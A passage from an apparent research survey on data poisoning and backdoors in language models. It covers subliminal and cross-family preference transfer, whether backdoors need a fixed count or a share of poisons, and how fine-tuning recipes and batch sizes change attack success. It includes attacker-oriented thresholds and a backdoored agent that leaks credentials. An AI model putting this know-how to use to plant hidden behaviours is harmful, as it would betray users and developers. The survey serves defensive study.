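The effect of a poison depends on its subject as much as on the student model. Draganov and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as the teacher to make datasets favouring 30 public figures, and trained Gemma-3 models of three sizes on each. Many of the figures gained favour with the students, and more of them did so in the larger models, but the size of the gain was hard to predict. Figures that a student already favoured tended to gain more, although this pattern was noisy in the largest model. These gains are relative to the model before training, not to a control trained on clean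 data.

### What carries the preference between families

A shared starting point cannot explain how a preference transferred from Gemma-3 to GPT-4.1. The other two possible explanations are associations that all models learn from similar pretraining data, and traces of meaning that remain in the answers after filtering. These overlap, because a trace of meaning can transfer between model families only if both models associate it with the same subject. The main difference between the two explanations is whether a reader could recognise the signal.

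Blank and colleagues explain why number lists should fail to pass on a trait between different models. They found that telling a model to love owls does much the same as adding a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers, to its internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. The vector makes the teacher talk about owls, but it also has side effects specific to that model, such as slightly different choices of number. Filtering removes the mentions of owls but leaves the side effects. A copy of the same model can imitate the side effects by learning the vector, which also makes it love owls. In another model, the same choices of number would correspond to some other vector.

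This theory predicts that traits a steering vector cannot induce should not transfer, even within one model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the four animals for which the vector had no effect did fail to transfer. The theory also predicts that transfer should fail between models. To test this, Blank and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B with their own vectors and measured whether that helped each predict the other's text. Steering OLMo made Qwen's number lists harder for it to predict. But steering did not help OLMo predict Qwen's unfiltered prose either, even though openly slanted prose often does transfer traits across families, so the test may miss transfer that would occur in training. The small effects that Tang and colleagues found between models suggest that such transfer is weak rather than absent.

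Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the number signal depends on meaning by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. Noise should drown out a signal that relied on learned associations, such as cats having nine lives, so the result suggests that much of the signal comes from accidental features of the individual model. Meaning may still play some part, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes acquired a trait similar to the teacher's rather than the same one.

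Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a theory that allows for transfer between families. For a system prompt $s$, a user's prompt $p$ and a response $r$, they propose that

$$\log \Pr(r \mid s, p) \approx \langle \psi(p, r), \phi(s) \rangle$$

where $\psi$ turns the training example into a vector and $\phi$ does the same for the instruction. An example leans towards a behaviour if an instruction to show that behaviour makes the response more probable. Most examples lean very slightly one way or the other, for no obvious reason, but thousands of slight leans in the same direction can add up to a visible change.

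Aden-Ali and colleagues used a teacher model to select such examples from existing preference data, and the effects transferred to student models from other families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found the same for flattery and misaligned behaviour, with random selections from the same data as a control.

The theory implies that transfer should fail when an example's lean in the teacher does not predict its lean in the student. That is plausible for number lists and less so for prose, but an attacker cannot determine from the formula alone which leans two families share. Aden-Ali and colleagues also expect selection to work less well on ordinary SFT data, where the examples are less varied and already collectively push the model towards some other behaviour. Under the interpretation in lecture notes from MIT, such data amplifies tendencies the model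 already has. If so, a preference should transfer poorly to a student with no leaning towards it, which would fit the larger gains for figures that students already admired.

Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn shared associations between subjects and patterns of wording or framing during pretraining. The OLMo results in Tang and colleagues' study weakly support this, as sharing a corpus helped transfer slightly more than sharing initial weights did. However, the Pythia models all trained on the same corpus, and transfer between them was still weak when their initial weights differed.

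The evidence for traces of meaning is somewhat stronger. When Draganov and colleagues trained Gemma-3 on 5,000 answers to the most open-ended requests, it named Catholicism more than half the time. With 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended requests, it did so less than 20% of the time. The teacher can express an outlook in a story but hardly at all in a temperature conversion. The effect also persisted through the data-level defences they tried, including rewording every answer, so it probably does not depend on exact wording.

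Critics object that Phantom Transfer is ordinary subtle generalization. On this view, the student sees thousands of answers that lean slightly towards an outlook and adopts it, much as it would from more obvious examples. They would reserve "subliminal" for signals that work only between copies of one model. In an informal test on an early version of the data, Claude Opus 4.5 had a description of the attack and read 1,000 examples from each dataset, with the overt ones removed. It identified three of the five subjects, missing Catholicism and Reagan. When the researchers repeated the test without the description on the three it had identified, it identified only one.

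A capable model from any family might learn to recognise a signal carried by the meaning of the answers, but not one that exists only in another model's internals. The critics are probably right that meaning explains most of the cross-family effect, because a signal carried by meaning should transfer to unrelated models.

Draganov and colleagues also made unfiltered data by adding a steering vector to a teacher, and some of it praised the target openly. Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2 mostly scored below 20% after training on this data, even on the looser count, although it should have worked better than the filtered answers if meaning were all that mattered. The steered data seems to have come from a smaller Gemma model than the main datasets did, which might account for part of the gap. Draganov and colleagues describe the result as confusing and have not identified which features of the text carry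 the preference.

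## Number of poisoned examples or share of the training data

An attacker who publishes a file of poisons cannot control how much other text a developer mixes with it. One developer may fine-tune on 10,000 examples and another on a million. If the poisons must make up a certain share of the training data, a file that works on the smaller dataset will be far too weak for the larger one. If success depends only on the number of poisons, the same file could work on both.

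For pretraining, count and share give very different estimates of how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. Suppose 250 are just enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on 12 billion tokens. With a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which is 1,250 times as large, the attacker would need 312,500 documents if the share matters, but still only about 250 if the count matters.

Researchers have found both patterns. The kind of behaviour the attacker plants probably explains much of the difference.

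### The same 250 documents in models of four sizes

The main evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters comes from Souly and colleagues, who pretrained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of data. They ran each of these eight combinations of model and corpus with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time.

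The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with the opening of an ordinary one, followed by the trigger and random tokens. The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 texts with and without the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, far above the threshold of 50.

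A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. As a share of the standard corpora for the smallest and largest models, that is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\ \text{billion}} = 0.0035\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}} = 0.00016\%$$

The largest model trained on almost 22 times as much text as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor either one. The backdoor also became effective at a similar stage of training in all the models, especially with 500 poisoned documents.

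The term "near-constant" in the paper's title is fair, but the threshold may still have grown somewhat with model size. Only three counts were tested, so the threshold at each size could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents, and it could have risen up to 2.5-fold from the smallest model to the largest without changing any of the outcomes. The results clearly rule out a rise in proportion to the data, which would have required more than 2,100 documents for the largest model. A 2.5-fold rise over a 22-fold increase in data would mean that the threshold grows roughly as the 0.3 power of the corpus size. If that trend continued to 15 trillion tokens, an attacker would still need fewer than 900 documents.

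Model size and corpus size mostly grew together in this experiment. Larger models may learn more from each poisoned example, as Bowen and colleagues found for some behaviours, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this could have offset the effect of the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the usual data keep model size fixed, but they cover only a fourfold range of corpus sizes. Developers often train small models on far more than the maximum of 40 tokens per parameter used here, and those models are the most likely exceptions to the finding that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough.

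### Tests on Pythia

The researchers also tried a different backdoor on Pythia, an open suite of models with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The trigger made the 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training from the halfway checkpoint and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. For a given number of poisoned examples seen, the attack success rate (ASR) was about the same at every rate.

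The share of each batch that was poisoned did make some difference. A model updates its weights once per batch of examples, and when more of a batch was poisoned, the attack needed more poisons in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so a second poison in the same batch adds less than one in the next batch. This would slightly favour an attacker whose documents are spread thinly through a large corpus.

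In another test, they fed fully poisoned batches to Pythia checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end. The ASR was high after four batches in each case, although the last checkpoint had trained on four times as much clean text as the earliest. This suggests that a model doesn't become much harder to poison as pretraining goes on, at least when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stays the same. The test provides little evidence about dilution, because all the clean text came before the poisons.

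### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can vary the amount of clean data much more widely while keeping the model fixed. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They used between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, randomly mixed with the poisoned ones, and trained each model for one pass over the data. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

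They fitted a formula to the results. With $n$ training examples in total, of which $\beta$ are poisons,

$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Solving for the number of poisons that gives a chosen ASR, below the formula's ceiling of 86%, yields

$$\beta \approx \frac{\ln \ln n - \ln \ln (0.86/\mathrm{ASR})}{-\ln 0.86}$$

Dataset size enters the formula only through $\ln \ln n$, which rises from 1.93 at 1,000 examples to 2.44 at 100,000. Dividing the difference by $-\ln 0.86$, or 0.15, gives 3.4, so an attacker would need only three or four more poisons to make up for a hundredfold increase in data. A computer search found the formula, and the researchers caution that others could fit about as well, so it summarizes these experiments but is not a reliable basis for extrapolation.

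GPT-3.5, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, showed the same pattern. For the language switch, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisons, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 needed more poisons than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method, so the reason is unclear.

For every poison in the Llama experiment, the researchers added one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. There were therefore always as many examples directly opposing the planted behaviour as poisons. Only the number of harmless, unrelated examples grew, and none of these taught the model to respond normally to the trigger. The experiment is strong evidence that unrelated data barely dilutes a backdoor, but it doesn't show what would happen if a larger dataset also contained more examples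 that contradicted the poisons.

### A higher threshold in an agent

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a more demanding behaviour in *SilentCall*. Their backdoored agent does what the user asks, but once the system date reaches a chosen year, it also runs a hidden command that leaks the user's credentials. They assume an attacker who trains and publishes the model but plants the backdoor by ordinary SFT, so the experiment still helps show how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs under SFT. Each poisoned example is a copy of a normal conversation with the date changed and the command added.

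In 161 LoRA fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, each with two passes through the data, the number of poisons ranged from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181. The backdoor counted as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisons reached that threshold, even when poisons made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisons.

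Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the count matters and the share doesn't. As further evidence, they point out that the runs show no steady trend when grouped by share:

| Poisons as a share of the data | Runs | Backdoor installed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 18 | 0 |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 |
| Over 65% | 4 | 4 |

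The success rate rises with share almost throughout, and the one dip, from 46% of runs to 35%, is small enough to be chance. But the number of clean examples varied only fourfold, so runs with more poisons usually had a higher share of them too, and grouping runs by share doesn't separate the two effects. The runs with fewer than 750 poisons are better evidence, because they failed at shares of up to 49%, while nearly half of the runs with a share of 25–35% succeeded.

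The runs in that comparison also differed in how much training they received, because each made two passes over its dataset, whatever the size. A run with 750 poisons and 795 clean examples had about 97 weight updates, while one with 750 poisons and 3,181 clean examples had about 246. Some of the failures at high poison shares may have come from too little training.

Random variation between runs also made the threshold less clear. Four runs on the same 2,000 poisons and 2,386 clean examples finished with almost identical training losses, but three had ASRs of 89% or more and the fourth had 23%. A developer could not have told from the training loss which runs had produced a working backdoor.

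The balance of clean and poisoned data affected whether the behaviour appeared only with its trigger. When the dataset had at least as many clean examples as poisons, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2% of untriggered requests. When poisons outnumbered clean examples, only 7 of 27 did. With 795 clean examples, the typical backdoored agent ran the hidden command on 94% of untriggered requests, which any user monitoring its commands would soon notice. A developer who adds clean data therefore helps an attacker stay hidden.

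### A preference that depends on the share

Draganov and colleagues got the opposite result with Phantom Transfer. They trained Gemma-3 on datasets of 5,000 or 10,000 examples, mixing clean answers with answers from a teacher model told to favour Catholicism. A dataset with 2,000 poisons and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisons and 6,000 clean examples, both of which are 40% poisoned. Other mixtures fitted the same pattern, and the researchers conclude that this attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned examples, not the number.

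Mixtures filled out with poisoned answers to narrow requests, such as arithmetic problems, worked significantly better than those filled out with clean answers. The narrow answers may have carried a weak signal of their own, or the clean answers may have moved the student back towards neutrality.

This is much less evidence than there is for a constant count. It comes from one preference and one student model, and the total data only doubled, whereas Souly and colleagues varied it a hundredfold in fine-tuning. But the result agrees with Churina and colleagues' finding about the proportion of false statements. Their training text also contained the true versions, so in both cases the clean data directly contradicted the poisons.

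### When clean data dilutes a poison

A simple calculation suggests why the two kinds of attack differ. A model trained to predict text does best when its probabilities match the frequencies in its data. Suppose there are $N$ poisons and $B$ clean examples, and the planted behaviour has no trigger, so that nothing in a question tells the model which kind of answer to expect. The best probability for the planted behaviour is then

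$$\frac{N}{N + B}$$

This is the poisoning rate, and every clean example lowers it. If the behaviour has a trigger, only clean examples that contain the trigger compete with the poisons. With $B_\tau$ of those, the best probability on a triggered question is

$$\frac{N}{N + B_\tau}$$

If nobody else uses the string, $B_\tau$ is zero and the probability is 1, however much clean data there is. The attacker then only has to supply enough poisons for the model to learn the link, which depends on their number rather than their share of the training data.

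Topics and common names should fall in between. Suppose the lighthouse prankster's 100 rhyming answers are the only ones about lighthouses in a dataset of 10,000. Every question about lighthouses in that dataset then gets a rhyme. A dataset of a million examples might also include 1,000 ordinary answers about lighthouses, and the best estimate of the probability of a rhyme would fall to 100 in 1,100, or 9%. If the trigger were a made-up word, the larger dataset would make no difference. A poison with a natural trigger may therefore be harder to transfer to a model trained on far more data, even though it is easier to set off by accident.

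The results above fit this account. The gibberish backdoor used an artificial trigger, and the clean conversations in *SilentCall* never contained the trigger year. By contrast, every neutral answer in the Phantom Transfer data competed with the poisons. However, none of these experiments tested the account directly by varying only how often clean examples contained the trigger. Phantom Transfer also used much higher poisoning rates than the other attacks and planted a general attitude rather than a specific response, either of which could contribute to the difference in results.

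The calculation also leaves out that clean data can help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisons can fail to plant a backdoor alone, yet plant it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task in the same format. They showed this for misaligned behaviour in language models and for an image classifier. According to their explanation, which they illustrate with a toy model, if every example contains both the trigger and the planted behaviour, the model can learn to link the behaviour to the trigger, the task or the format. Clean examples share the task and format but contain neither the trigger nor the behaviour, so adding them links the behaviour to the trigger specifically.

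A defender who tests a suspicious file by training a model on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that would appear if the file were part of a larger dataset. Diluting the file with similar clean data may not be safe either.

### A theory of damage to clean text

One mathematical theory relates the effect of poisoning to its rate, though it concerns a different effect. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan ask how much a model's predictions of clean text suffer as the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$ rises. They define the damage $\Delta$ as the relative increase in perplexity over a matching model trained without poisons, and find that in their pretraining experiments it approximately follows

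$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Neither $C$ nor $a$ is the same for every model, and $a$ is generally not a whole number.

That is surprising, because we would expect $a = 2$ from ordinary smooth training. A fully trained model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. Poisoning shifts its weights by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near a smooth minimum, the loss rises with the square of that distance.

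To explain other exponents, Halder and colleagues exactly solve a simplified model, a linear regression that estimates $P$ weights from $D$ examples, each carrying information about only one weight. A few of the clean examples are extremely large. The chance that an example's size exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$, so a smaller $q$ means more extreme examples. The learner caps each example's influence at a level $\tau$. A higher cap keeps more of the information in the large clean examples but lets poisons do more harm, so the best cap depends on the poisoning rate.

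The answer depends on how much data there is for each weight. Leaving out most of the constants, the results are:

| | Few examples per weight | Many examples per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Damage with cap $\tau$ | $\tau^{-q} + \varepsilon\tau^{2}$ | $\left(\tau^{-(q-1)} + \varepsilon\tau\right)^{2}$ |
| Best cap | $\varepsilon^{-1/(q+2)}$ | $\varepsilon^{-1/q}$ |
| Damage with the best cap | $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$ | $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$ |
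| Exponent $a$ when $q = 2$ | 0.5 | 1 |

When data is scarce, most weights receive no poisoned examples, but a weight that does receive one has little clean data to offset it and can end up far from its correct value. The poisoning rate then determines how many weights are corrupted. When data is plentiful, every weight receives many clean and many poisoned examples, and the rate determines how far each weight moves. With $q = 2$, cutting the poisoning rate to a tenth reduces the damage about 3.2-fold when data is scarce and tenfold when it is plentiful. Simulations of the simplified model matched the predicted exponents.

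The step from this regression to real language models relies on assumptions that Halder and colleagues describe as unproven. They treat a limited training time as a kind of cap, because training learns some directions in the space of weights quickly and barely moves along others. They also assume that the slow directions follow a heavy-tailed distribution, for which they have some numerical evidence from a small model. If the remaining error on clean data shrinks with training time $T$ as $T^{-b}$, and the influence of the poison grows as $T^{c}$, the exponent is

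$$a = \frac{2b}{b + c}$$

This holds only when the training time is close to the point where the two effects balance. It also may not hold for very small poisoning rates.

The theory doesn't predict the two patterns in the backdoor and preference experiments. In both of its cases, the damage falls as the share of poisons falls, so neither matches an attack that works equally well with the same number of documents in a corpus 22 times as large. The theory also measures damage to performance on clean text, which a good backdoor leaves almost unchanged. A weight with too little clean data to offset a poison loosely resembles a trigger that no clean example contains, but a prediction based on that resemblance would require a theory of ASR.

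### Thresholds from one setting to another

The published thresholds do not give a single number of poisoned examples that applies to all models, even if the number needed for an artificial trigger is nearly constant.

| Experiment | Passes through the data | Number of poisons and result | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, pretraining | 1 | 100 failed, 250 worked | 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens for 250, in the standard corpora |
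| Souly and colleagues, switch to German, Pythia 6.9B | 1 | About 4,100, in four batches, gave a high ASR | 100% of those batches |
| Souly and colleagues, switch to German, GPT-3.5 | 1 | 50 to 90 gave an ASR above 80% | 0.05% to 9% |
| Souly and colleagues, harmful compliance, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 100 gave an ASR of 96% in one model | 10% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, hidden command, Qwen3-4B | 2 | None worked below 750, and many did from about 1,000 | 24% to 56% for 1,000 |
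| Draganov and colleagues, preference, Gemma-3 | 2 | 2,000 of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 of 10,000 | 40% |
| Hu and colleagues, hidden command, pretraining | 1, then clean post-training | 250 gave 0% at three sizes, while 50,000 gave 20.8% at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.6% at 0.6 billion | 0.00005% to 0.0003% for 250, and 0.025% to 0.07% for 50,000 |

The range is even wider when the attacker can choose the examples. Muhamed and colleagues planted a refusal backdoor in Llama-3-8B with only four, reaching an ASR of 76%. But 50,000 documents were too few for the smallest agent in the table, whose backdoor also had to survive further training. The number of poisons needed can therefore differ more than ten-thousandfold between attacks, even though it can stay nearly constant while the clean data grows a hundredfold.

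The numbers vary partly because the studies count different things. A poisoned pretraining document averaged 1,680 tokens, far more than a short answer in a fine-tuning set. *SilentCall* used two passes through the data, so its 750 poisons amount to 1,500 exposures. The criteria for success also differ, and Hu and colleagues count one hit in 32 attempts as a success.

In the two language-switching experiments, GPT-3.5 learned to switch to German after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, while the Pythia test used about 4,100. But GPT-3.5 updated its weights after every example and Pythia after every 1,024, so GPT-3.5 needed dozens of updates on poisoned data and Pythia only four. GPT-3.5 therefore looks easier to poison if we count examples, but harder if we count updates, and an attacker couldn't use either count from one model as a threshold for the other.

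The difficulty of the behaviour probably matters too. Producing gibberish needs only a crude change in the output, while the agent in *SilentCall* has to add one exact command to otherwise normal work, and only in the right year. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more data. The agent results suggest that they do, although the models and training methods also differ.

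It is safest for defenders not to rely on a low poisoning rate, because a file that makes up 0.001% of a corpus may still contain enough documents to plant a backdoor. An attacker can reasonably expect the number of poisons that worked on one model to work on the same model with more unrelated data, but that number is a poor guide if the developer trains the model differently. When Souly and colleagues changed only the learning rate for GPT-3.5 on a dataset of 1,000 examples, they needed 20 poisons to reach an ASR of 80% at the highest rate and 90 at the lowest.

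## How the fine-tuning recipe changes the effect of the same poison

The learning rate is one of several settings that a developer chooses and an attacker has to guess. Two companies could fine-tune the same Qwen model on the same lighthouse file and get different results because one adds maths problems and the other general questions, or because one trains all the weights and the other uses LoRA. In some experiments, such choices changed the attack success rate (ASR) more than switching to another model family did.

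### What else is in the mixture

Few tests keep one poison fixed and change the public instruction set around it. The clearest is by Clarke and colleagues. Each of their poisons paired a trigger, a system prompt asking the model to game the marking criteria of a small task, with an answer that did so. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on sets of 970 examples, 20% of which were poisons. They then asked it unrelated questions and had another model judge how often its answers were misaligned, meaning broadly harmful.

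| Clean examples mixed with the poisons | Misaligned answers with the trigger |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to the same kind of task | 15.7% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 9.7% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 8.8% |
| Open-Platypus (science and logic) | 7.6% |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 6.0% |

With the trigger, the rate was 4.3% before fine-tuning and 6.7% after training on poisons alone. The same poisons therefore had almost no effect in one mixture and a clear effect in another. The smaller differences in the table may be noise, because each setting had only three runs and the figures use each run's highest rate during training.

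General instruction data had no effect in two other experiments by the same researchers. In one, the poisons were 5,000 lists of numbers, written by a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German, in reply to prompts containing a certain first name. Training on these lists alone never made the model answer in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written without the instruction, for prompts without the name, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts with the name and to none of the others. Replacing all the clean lists with Alpaca examples returned the rate to 0%. Replacing half of them lowered it from 33.6% to either 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the Alpaca answers.

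Neither extra training time nor a larger number of poisons explains the effect of the clean lists. Training on the poisons alone for as many updates as the largest mixture still gave 0%, and using 20 times as many poisons without clean data gave at most 4%. The effect also occurs with poisons other than hidden signals in numbers. In the other experiment, training on 600 answers giving obsolete names for birds made Qwen3-8B write like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of triggered answers. Adding 20,000 current bird names raised this to 71.9%.

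Muhamed and colleagues conclude instead that the strength of a poison set depends mainly on its own content. When they gave a model that predicts this strength extra information about the clean data, its predictions barely improved. But if every trial run for a given backdoor used the same clean data, as in their main comparisons, that information could not have helped the model rank the sets.

### How contrast teaches a condition

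Clarke and colleagues use a small regression to show how contrasting clean examples can tie a behaviour to its trigger. Let $\theta$ be the strength of the planted behaviour in the poisons, $b_{\text{task}}$ the part that the model attributes to the task and its format, and $b_{\text{trig}}$ the part it attributes to the trigger. Every poison contains both, so the poisons require only that

$$b_{\text{task}} + b_{\text{trig}} = \theta$$

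Many splits satisfy this. The regression favours small changes to the model by adding a penalty, $a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$. The trigger is only a name in a longer prompt, so attributing the behaviour to it takes a larger change, and $c$ is much greater than $a$. The split with the lowest penalty gives the trigger

$$b_{\text{trig}} = \frac{a}{a + c}\,\theta$$

With the values that the researchers chose for illustration, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, that is about 3% of the behaviour. An ordinary conversation can contain the trigger but not the number task, so the behaviour hardly appears there. Clean examples of the task push $b_{\text{task}}$ towards zero, which leaves the trigger as the only way to fit the poisons. With $n_p$ poisons and $n_c$ clean examples, the share attributed to the trigger is

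$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. For 5,000 poisons, 100,000 clean examples raise $L$ from 3% to 76% if $q = 1$, to 37% if $q = 0.01$, and not at all if $q = 0$. The number of poisons still sets a ceiling. With 500 poisons, $L$ cannot exceed 25% however much clean data the developer adds.

Activations measured in two models from the German-speaking experiment are consistent with this account. In a model trained only on poisons, the activations moved slightly towards those of a model told to speak German, whether or not the prompt contained the name. In a model trained on the mixture, they moved about six times that far when the prompt contained the name and hardly at all when it didn't. However, the regression predicts that poisons alone should fail however many are used, and Gemma-3-4B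 learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisons without any clean data.

Contrast between triggered poisons and clean examples can also confine an easily taught behaviour to prompts that contain the trigger. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, after which 19% to 25% of its answers to other questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 general instruction examples lowered this rate to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the same as the original model's 4.8%. When they added a trigger to the poisons and used the same kind of clean data, the rate was 49% to 54% with the trigger and at most 5.4% without it. The trigger was an explicit request for bad behaviour, which may have helped, but a meaningless tag also produced a rate of 39% to 44% with 6,000 poisons. These results support the explanation that clean data competes with a poison mainly when nothing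 in the prompt distinguishes the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

The data in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments on Llama already included refusals that matched each poison and contrasted with it. A developer whose data lacks such examples might see a weaker backdoor from the same number of poisons.

### Which tokens the loss covers

A developer can compute the loss on the answers alone or on every token, including the questions. Sun and colleagues compared the two by fine-tuning models with LoRA on their poisoned poems. Including the questions cut the mean ASR from 38.6% to 17.7%, but the three models responded very differently.

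| Model | Loss on answers only | Loss on all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 4.4% |

Qwen was slightly easier to poison than Gemma with one kind of loss and far harder with the other. The choice of loss, which many papers mention only briefly, can therefore change which model family ranks as more vulnerable.

Sun and colleagues suggest that question tokens dilute the poison when the loss includes them. The size of this effect should depend on how long the clean answers are. In a typical training set, the poisons made up 3,000 of 171,000 tokens, or 1.8%. If the 1,000 clean answers averaged 20 tokens each and nearly all the poisoned tokens were in the poems, the poisons would make up about 13% of the tokens counted when the loss covers only answers. Longer clean answers would narrow this gap, and including questions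 in the loss would then probably protect the model less. Dilution doesn't explain why Qwen's ASR fell so much more than Gemma's on the same data.

Neither including the questions in the loss nor excluding them is safer against every poison, because training on the questions can also make a different attack possible. The 2025 paper *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* describes a backdoor that makes a downloaded model leak the questions from whatever data a developer later uses to fine-tune it. When the loss excluded the questions, the model didn't memorise them and the attack failed.

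### Full fine-tuning or LoRA

Switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, had the largest effect of any recipe choice in Sun and colleagues' study. Mean ASR across the same three models was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. Adding LoRA weights to more parts of the network raised the mean only slightly, to 44.1%. The researchers suggest that LoRA concentrates the effect of the poisons in a small set of weights, while full fine-tuning spreads it out.

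But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning. Developers often do this, so the comparison is realistic, but it doesn't show that training all the weights protected the models. A lower learning rate can weaken a poison by itself, as Souly and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to try several learning rates for each method and compare models that had learned the clean tasks equally well.

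*SCOUT*, a 2025 paper on detecting poisoned data, reports the opposite result for text classifiers. Full fine-tuning made the backdoors stronger than LoRA did, and it also raised accuracy on the clean tasks by an average of 6.3 points. Perhaps whichever method learns more from the data overall also learns more from the poisons.

Full fine-tuning doesn't prevent poisoning. Muhamed and colleagues fully fine-tuned a Qwen3-4B shopping agent on 200 clean examples and two poisons. The strongest pair of poisons they selected made the agent pick the attacker's product 91% of the time, while random pairs averaged 8.5%.

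The effect of a poison can also depend on when the experimenter stops training. Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on the German poisons and clean lists in nine runs with LoRA and nine with full fine-tuning, again using a lower learning rate for full fine-tuning. All 18 runs learned the backdoor, and a test after five passes through the data would have found it with both methods. After 20 passes, all nine LoRA runs still had it, at rates of 78% to 98%, but the rate had fallen to 0% in six of the nine full fine-tuning runs.

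Bowen and colleagues compared model sizes using only LoRA, and thought full fine-tuning was unlikely to give substantially different results. The later findings make that assumption less reliable, although none of those studies tested whether full fine-tuning would change the size trend.

### Full batches, mini-batches and optimizers

Muhamed and colleagues used full-batch training for their main results. In full-batch training, a model updates its weights once per pass through the data, using every example together, which makes an experiment easier to reproduce. Developers normally use mini-batches, with many smaller updates per pass.

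When the clean data was doubled for the strongest Llama-3-8B poison sets, the ASR under full-batch training fell from 72%, 92% and 74% to 0% for all three backdoors. With mini-batches of 32 examples, the backdoors partly survived. The ASR reached as high as 71% in individual runs, but results varied a lot between the five random seeds, so that figure is not typical.

Some arithmetic suggests why the two methods differ. Suppose there are $k$ poisons, $C$ clean examples and $E$ passes through the data. If each update averages over its batch, the total weight of the poisons across all updates is

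$$E\,\frac{k}{k + C} \quad\text{for full batches, and}\quad E\,\frac{k}{b} \quad\text{for mini-batches of size } b$$

The refusal backdoor used four poisons, 200 clean examples and 50 passes. The poisons' share of the batch, summed over every update, is 0.98 for full-batch training and 6.25 for mini-batches of 32. Doubling the clean data cuts the full-batch total to 0.50 but leaves the mini-batch total unchanged, because each poison still makes up one thirty-second of its batch. This calculation ignores how the optimizer rescales updates and how the clean examples counteract the poisons, but it shows that mini-batch training gave the poisons far more influence.

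The comparison therefore mixes two differences, batch size and number of updates. With 400 clean examples, mini-batch training made about 650 updates and full-batch training made 50. Muhamed and colleagues attribute the backdoors' survival to the noise that mini-batches introduce, but the extra updates alone could explain it. A full-batch run with 650 updates would help distinguish the two explanations.

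Either way, a company that tested the larger dataset with full batches would have seen an ASR of 0% and might have approved it. Another company could then have fine-tuned the same model on the same dataset in the usual way and ended up with a working backdoor.

Larger batches can favour the attacker. Clarke and colleagues mixed 500 of their German poisons with 100,000 clean lists and tried five batch sizes, with three runs each. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 never produced the backdoor, even though they meant many more updates. One run with batches of 128 produced it, and all three runs with batches of 256 showed at least a trace of German. The backdoor seemed to need about one poison per batch on average. Their regression doesn't account for batches, so it can't explain this result.

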